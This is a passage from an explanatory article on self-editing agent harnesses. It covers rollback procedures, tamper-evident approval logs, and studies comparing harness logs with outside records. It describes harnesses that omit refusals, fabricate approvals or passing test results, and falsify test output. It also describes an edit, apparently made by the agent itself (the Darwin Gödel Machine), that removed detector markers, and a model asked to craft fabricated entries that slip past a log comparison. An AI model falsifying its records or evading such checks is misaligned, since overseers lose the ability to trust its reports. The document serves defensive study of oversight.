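The most aggressive optimization saved 17 percentage points more than the two fully correct rules, but some of that saving came from skipping necessary checks. One repair shows how much such a check can add to a program's cost. The program kept using a consent after the user had withdrawn it, because it never compared the stored consent with the current state. In a test with two requests before the withdrawal and two after, it carried out all four. The repaired version carried out the first two and refused the others, but it asked the user four times instead of once, and its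 cost rose from 16 units to 50.

Blocking unauthorized actions at the service, much as a gateway outside the harness would, prevented every unauthorized effect, but 35 of the 288 programs still didn't work properly. A company with such a gateway should still test and replace faulty versions, though a delay would then usually lead to missed work instead of an unapproved payment.

These savings leave out the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work before the next edit, testing cost more than the optimization saved. At 100 batches per version, the total cost including tests was about 35% below the founder's with validated rollback and 37% below with full tests from the start. Both figures count only service calls, not the cost of the model that writes the edits.

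### A procedure for the next version

Let *H*ₜ be the set of stored versions that pass the tests in round *t*, including the founder if it passes. The results support a stricter rule than keeping the incumbent:

1. Test the incumbent and the new proposals against the current contract after every edit, and also whenever the service, its permission rules or the tests change. Ignore earlier scores.
2. If any of them passes, run the best one.
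3. If none passes, test the stored versions and run the best one in *H*ₜ.
4. If *H*ₜ is empty too, pause all protected effects until a version passes.
5. Choose the next parent separately. If repeated edits to the current code fail, give the editor the founder.

A pause could apply only to the accounts agent's payments. The agent could still read invoices and prepare requests, as long as something outside the harness holds the payments back.

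Rollback needs an exact copy of the old version. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, compared two ways to undo prompt edits to a customer-service agent. Restoring a stored copy brought back the old behaviour, to within normal variation between runs. When the system generated an undo instead, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than normal.

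Restoring the earlier prompt or code may not be enough. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a recovery package, tested in advance, that can also include tool versions, routing settings and steps for converting stored data back. If an edit changes the format in which the harness stores approvals, the older version might be unable to read them and would then refuse payments that people had approved. Lonkar tested the statistical part of the proposal only in simulations, but the advice on recovery is ordinary good engineering.

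Something outside the harness must also have the authority to stop it because, as Krentsel and colleagues note, a version that hangs can't hand over to its replacement. A person should also learn of the pause. Wang and Qi's platform records "refuse" separately from "reject", along with the reason, so that a change the system can't judge doesn't wait forever unnoticed.

None of this undoes what a faulty version has already done. In Wang and Qi's experiment, prompt changes altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation while they were live, and no rollback could repair those. For payments, the company would have to ask for the money back. (Whether a restored version also regains its old permissions is a matter for the ledger outside the harness.)

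### Where the experiments stop

The programs in these experiments are small, and a production harness has many more places where a stale answer can go unnoticed. The editors also stayed fixed, whereas some real systems rewrite their own improvement process. Zhang and colleagues tried their methods on longer customer-service conversations, with mixed results. The agents sometimes still proposed the forbidden action after a user withdrew consent, but they did so no more often after six rounds of edits than before.

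The researchers also assumed that the validator, the program that runs the tests and decides what passes, was correct. Wang and Qi found a counterexample on their own platform, where a model judged whether training data was varied enough. In 9 of 37 configurations, the model gave the same score however unbalanced the data was and reported no error. A validator like that would approve every fallback. Wang and Qi recommend removing the property the validator is supposed to measure and checking that the score changes, much as mutation testing does for an approval suite.

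Finally, people outside the loop wrote the contract, and the new tests were introduced at the same time as the new rule. In companies, the tests usually come later. If delegation goes live on Monday and nobody adds a test for it until Friday, the cached version can make unauthorized payments for four days while passing every test. For payments, it may be better to forbid the cache and use the 12 units for a fresh check each time.

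## Logs that an outsider can check

After four days of unauthorized payments, a company needs a log to work out which payments were wrong, which version of the harness made them, and whether anyone had approved them. This makes the log a checkpoint too, and when a rule or a classifier lets an action through, the log may be the only place where a person sees the decision. In most agents the harness writes the log, so a harness edit can damage it too.

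### What an entry needs

For the $120 payment to the printer, a useful record would contain:

| Field | Example | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Harness version | Fingerprint 8c41… | Which code was running |
| Policy version | Fingerprint 27de… | Which rules the gate applied |
| Exact action | Pay 12000 cents (USD) to printer-01 | What the decision covered |
| Decision | Dana approved at 14:50; approval 31, expires 15:00 | Who decided, and for how long |
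| Result | Bank receipt 5520, 14:52 | Whether the payment happened |

The decision field must show whether the decision came from a person or from a rule or classifier. It should also record refusals, because three refused requests followed by an approval may be a sign that the agent wore someone down. Under the recording invariant, the decision enters the log before the payment happens, so the result has to go in a separate entry with the same approval number.

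With both version fields, the company can list every payment that the faulty version made. The harness shouldn't report its own version, because an edit could leave the old number unchanged. The program that starts the harness can compute the fingerprint instead. Gertler and colleagues recommend a similar check at startup to identify the recorder and the initial state. They also recommend sequence checks that expose gaps, and a declaration of anything the recorder can't observe.

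### What a hash chain can show

A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ).

Here ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. A short log might look like this (the hash values are invented):

| Entry | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana approves $120 to the printer | 4be1… |
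| 2 | Dana refuses $9,500 to the consultancy | 90c7… |
| 3 | The bank pays $120 to the printer | e25a… |

If someone later changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2, its hash will no longer be 90c7…, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. A forger could make the chain consistent again by recomputing the hashes of entries 2 and 3, but the final hash would no longer be e25a… and an outsider who had kept a copy of that value would still detect the change. This is why some systems send the latest hash to a public timestamping service.

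None of this helps if the log was wrong from the start. If the harness writes "Dana approves $9,500" when Dana refused, it computes a valid hash of a false entry. If it never writes entry 2, the remaining two entries form a valid chain. An outside copy of the last hash won't reveal either problem, because nobody changed the log afterwards.

Signatures have the same limit when the harness holds the key. A signature from Dana's phone is better evidence because the harness cannot produce one to fake her approval, but it could still leave her refusal out of the log.

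In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on aider, a coding harness. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model had never written, claiming that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

### Sixteen harnesses that write their own records

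Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They looked for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it, and found none. Three frameworks kept an append-only log, but the harness itself wrote it. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model classified the frameworks, citing files and line numbers, and a model from another company gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen. The researchers left out Claude Code because its source isn't public.

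Harnesses also lose information when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked at least one tool call that the model had made. Altogether, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the other two are unexplained.

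The gaps depended on the model as well as the harness. The researchers' checks found misleading SWE-agent records in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. Their thresholds missed four of the 19 incomplete GPT-5.5 records. Switching to a new model can therefore make a log less complete even if nobody edits the harness. The other four harnesses they ran did much better, producing only 2 of the 33 misleading records that the checks found among 365 unaltered ones.

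The missing calls never ran, so these gaps hid no completed actions. They would still matter in an approval log, because a reviewer would not learn what the agent had tried to do.

### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reader can spot a false record by looking for contradictions. They used records from five harnesses working on fourteen coding tasks. They copied each of 115 records and changed the copy in one place, by removing an entry, rewriting one, or adding one for an event that had never happened. Three language models and a panel of volunteers then judged the originals and the copies separately.

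| Reader | Altered records identified | Unaltered records wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini identified the most altered records, but it also rejected two in five genuine ones. Sonnet 5 was better at telling altered records from genuine ones, but it still missed half of the altered ones. The researchers deliberately made the alterations hard to spot, revising their method five times, until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one. Clumsier changes would presumably be easier to find.

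Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek had particular difficulty detecting omissions. When the researchers asked directly whether the aider records were faithful, Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did much better on the invented paragraph, which Sonnet 5 flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. That paragraph described a test run that had no output anywhere in the record, which gave the models a discrepancy to notice. But when the researchers asked Sonnet 5 only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented paragraph as the agent's own report every time.

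The three models reading the record correctly named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated how well the record supported their answers. Each model had to say which of its quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, and the share it claimed was 18 to 55 percentage points too high. A company that asks a model to review its approval logs could get a correct account of most runs but too much confidence in the evidence.

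Newer models may notice more contradictions. They would have the same trouble detecting an omission that leaves no contradiction, because a record with one refusal removed can be identical to the record of a run in which nobody refused anything.

### Comparing two records in both directions

The alternative is a second record that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues collected theirs at two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply, and the sandbox logged every process start and file change. Both wrote to an append-only database outside the harness.

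A program then splits each record into units, such as one message, one tool call or one tool output, and looks for exact matches. If *L* is the set of units in the outside record and *R* the set in the harness's record, then

- *L* \ *R*, the units only in the outside record, are omissions;
- *R* \ *L*, the units only in the harness's record, are fabrications or rewritten entries.

Both directions are necessary. Applied to the accounts agent, with the bank and the approval service supplying the outside record, the comparison might look like this:

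| Event | Outside record | Harness's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana approves $120 | Yes | Yes | None |
| The bank pays $120 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Dana approves $9,500 | No | Yes | Fabrication |
| Dana refuses $9,500 | Yes | No | Omission |

A few mismatches are legitimate, because a harness adds some text of its own, such as error messages. Each log format therefore needs a short list of exemptions. The researchers defined these by an entry's position in the record, never by its wording, because a harness could otherwise hide a false entry by phrasing it like an error message.

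The comparison found all 28 false aider records. The harder tests used altered records that the program read one at a time, without the originals:

| | Held-out records (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Rules fixed in advance (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
| Fabrications found | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Rewrites found | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| All alterations found | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |
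| Unaltered records wrongly flagged | 1 of 115 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 column is the stronger evidence because the researchers fixed every rule before those runs began. For the held-out records, they wrote some of the exemptions after seeing the false alarms. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The comparison reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 GPT-5.5 records, but SWE-agent had really dropped those calls.

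A result of 0 in 84 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3/84, or 3.6%. The program flagged every unaltered record when the researchers compared that record with the outside record of a different run, so the rules were not too lax to find anything. The researchers later extended the GPT-5.5 test to two more harnesses, where the program raised no false alarms on 56 unaltered records and found 52 of 56 alterations.

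### Gaps in the outside record

The proxy records only what passes between the harness and the model. A run's final tool output never goes back to the model, so the harness can change it without creating a mismatch. That explains the one rewrite missed in the GPT-5.5 test. The comparison also excludes the prompts that a harness writes, since no outside source can confirm them.

A harness could also give the model the same false information that it puts in the log. The researchers built one that replaced the output of a failed test with a passing result before the model or the log received it. The proxy recorded the false result, but the sandbox had saved the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit codes exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs. Model traffic is therefore not enough to verify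 an approval. If an edited harness sends the model a false message that Dana agreed, the proxy will record that too, and only the service that collects Dana's answers can show that she didn't.

Copied entries caused another problem. The researchers gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to add fabricated entries that the program would miss. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine message, because it checked only whether the message existed somewhere in the outside record. A stricter version lets each outside message match only one log entry, with an exception for repeated tool outputs. It caught all 50 attempts in the next round but raised two false alarms on 21 unaltered records from one harness. An approval log needs the stricter version because a copied approval could otherwise make a second payment look authorized.

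The harness must also be unable to change the outside record. In the early runs, all five harnesses inherited the database login and could have added entries to the record, although none did. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers gave each writer its own account and blocked all network access except through the proxy.

Whoever runs the proxy and the database could still rewrite the outside record. The model's provider keeps its own copies of the calls, so the proxy's copies can be checked against them. In the GPT-5.5 test, all 708 calls matched exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. Payment records can be checked against the bank's statement in the same way.

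The overhead is small. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, and the basic mechanism took about 230 lines of code. The database was 2.8 times the size of the harness's own records, mostly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. Storing only what the comparison needs would reduce that to 1.08 times. Setting up the isolation and writing a parsing rule for each log format probably take more effort than the rest.

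The evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the study did not test approvals. Three of the five harnesses normally ask for confirmation, but the researchers answered every question in advance. Matching approvals should be easier than matching free text, because an approval has a serial number and an exact action, but nobody has measured whether it is.

### Checking an edit to the logging code

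A self-editing agent may well change its own logging, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it removed the markers a detector relied on. A developer can test such an edit by running the old and new versions of the agent on the same scripted requests and comparing each log with the outside record.

Suppose the script has 20 payment requests, and the stand-in approver accepts 12 and refuses 8. Three edits would give these results:

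| Version | Only in the outside record | Only in the harness's log |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Stops logging refusals to save space | 8 refusals | 0 |
| Logs "approved" as soon as the prompt appears | 8 refusals | 8 approvals |
| Logs each approval after the payment | 0 | 0 |

The last edit breaks the recording invariant, but the comparison finds nothing because both records contain the same entries. The regression test that makes the log unavailable would catch it.

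Dai and colleagues' method can subtract mismatches that already appeared in a normal run of the same task, so that only new ones count. This reduces noise but can hide old faults. If SWE-agent were the starting version, its dropped calls would be part of the baseline and would be left out of every later comparison. A person should therefore account for every mismatch in the starting version's log before using it as the baseline, and do so again when the model changes.

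An edit that changes the log's format may break the parsing rule. This happened in the study with a database from the harness opencode. A script that read an exported copy as plain text reported 7 to 36 missing messages in every unaltered record and detected only 3 of 8 real omissions. Once the researchers decoded the export properly, the false findings disappeared and all 8 omissions showed up. If the editor could rewrite the parsing rule along with the format, it could make the rule skip an inconvenient entry. The rule therefore belongs in the trusted base, and it may be simpler to keep the format of approval entries fixed and let the editor change the rest of the log.

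The outside record also reduces the damage when a logging edit does get through. A detector that counts tool runs from the sandbox's process list doesn't rely on markers in the harness's log, so it would still work if an edit removed them.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help providers and users monitor the system in operation.

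An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 set the current dates (full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database). The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules (Annex I). An agent that only pays a company's invoices would probably be in neither group.

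Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A self-editing agent might lose the exemption through its own edits, although the amendment does not define how large a change has to be to count.

The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A harness edit that removed a legally required human check would seem to qualify, so the log would have to help identify it. That is hard unless the log records harness and policy versions, which Article 12 doesn't mention.

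Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article does not expressly require logs to name the person who approved an action. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't fulfill Article 12's purpose because they don't show how people exercised oversight.

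Technical standards may settle some of these details. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes a draft European standard on logging that went out for comment in May 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June, but neither standard was finished at that point. Article 12 itself doesn't require a record from anyone other than the system's own software, so a log that only the harness writes could satisfy it.
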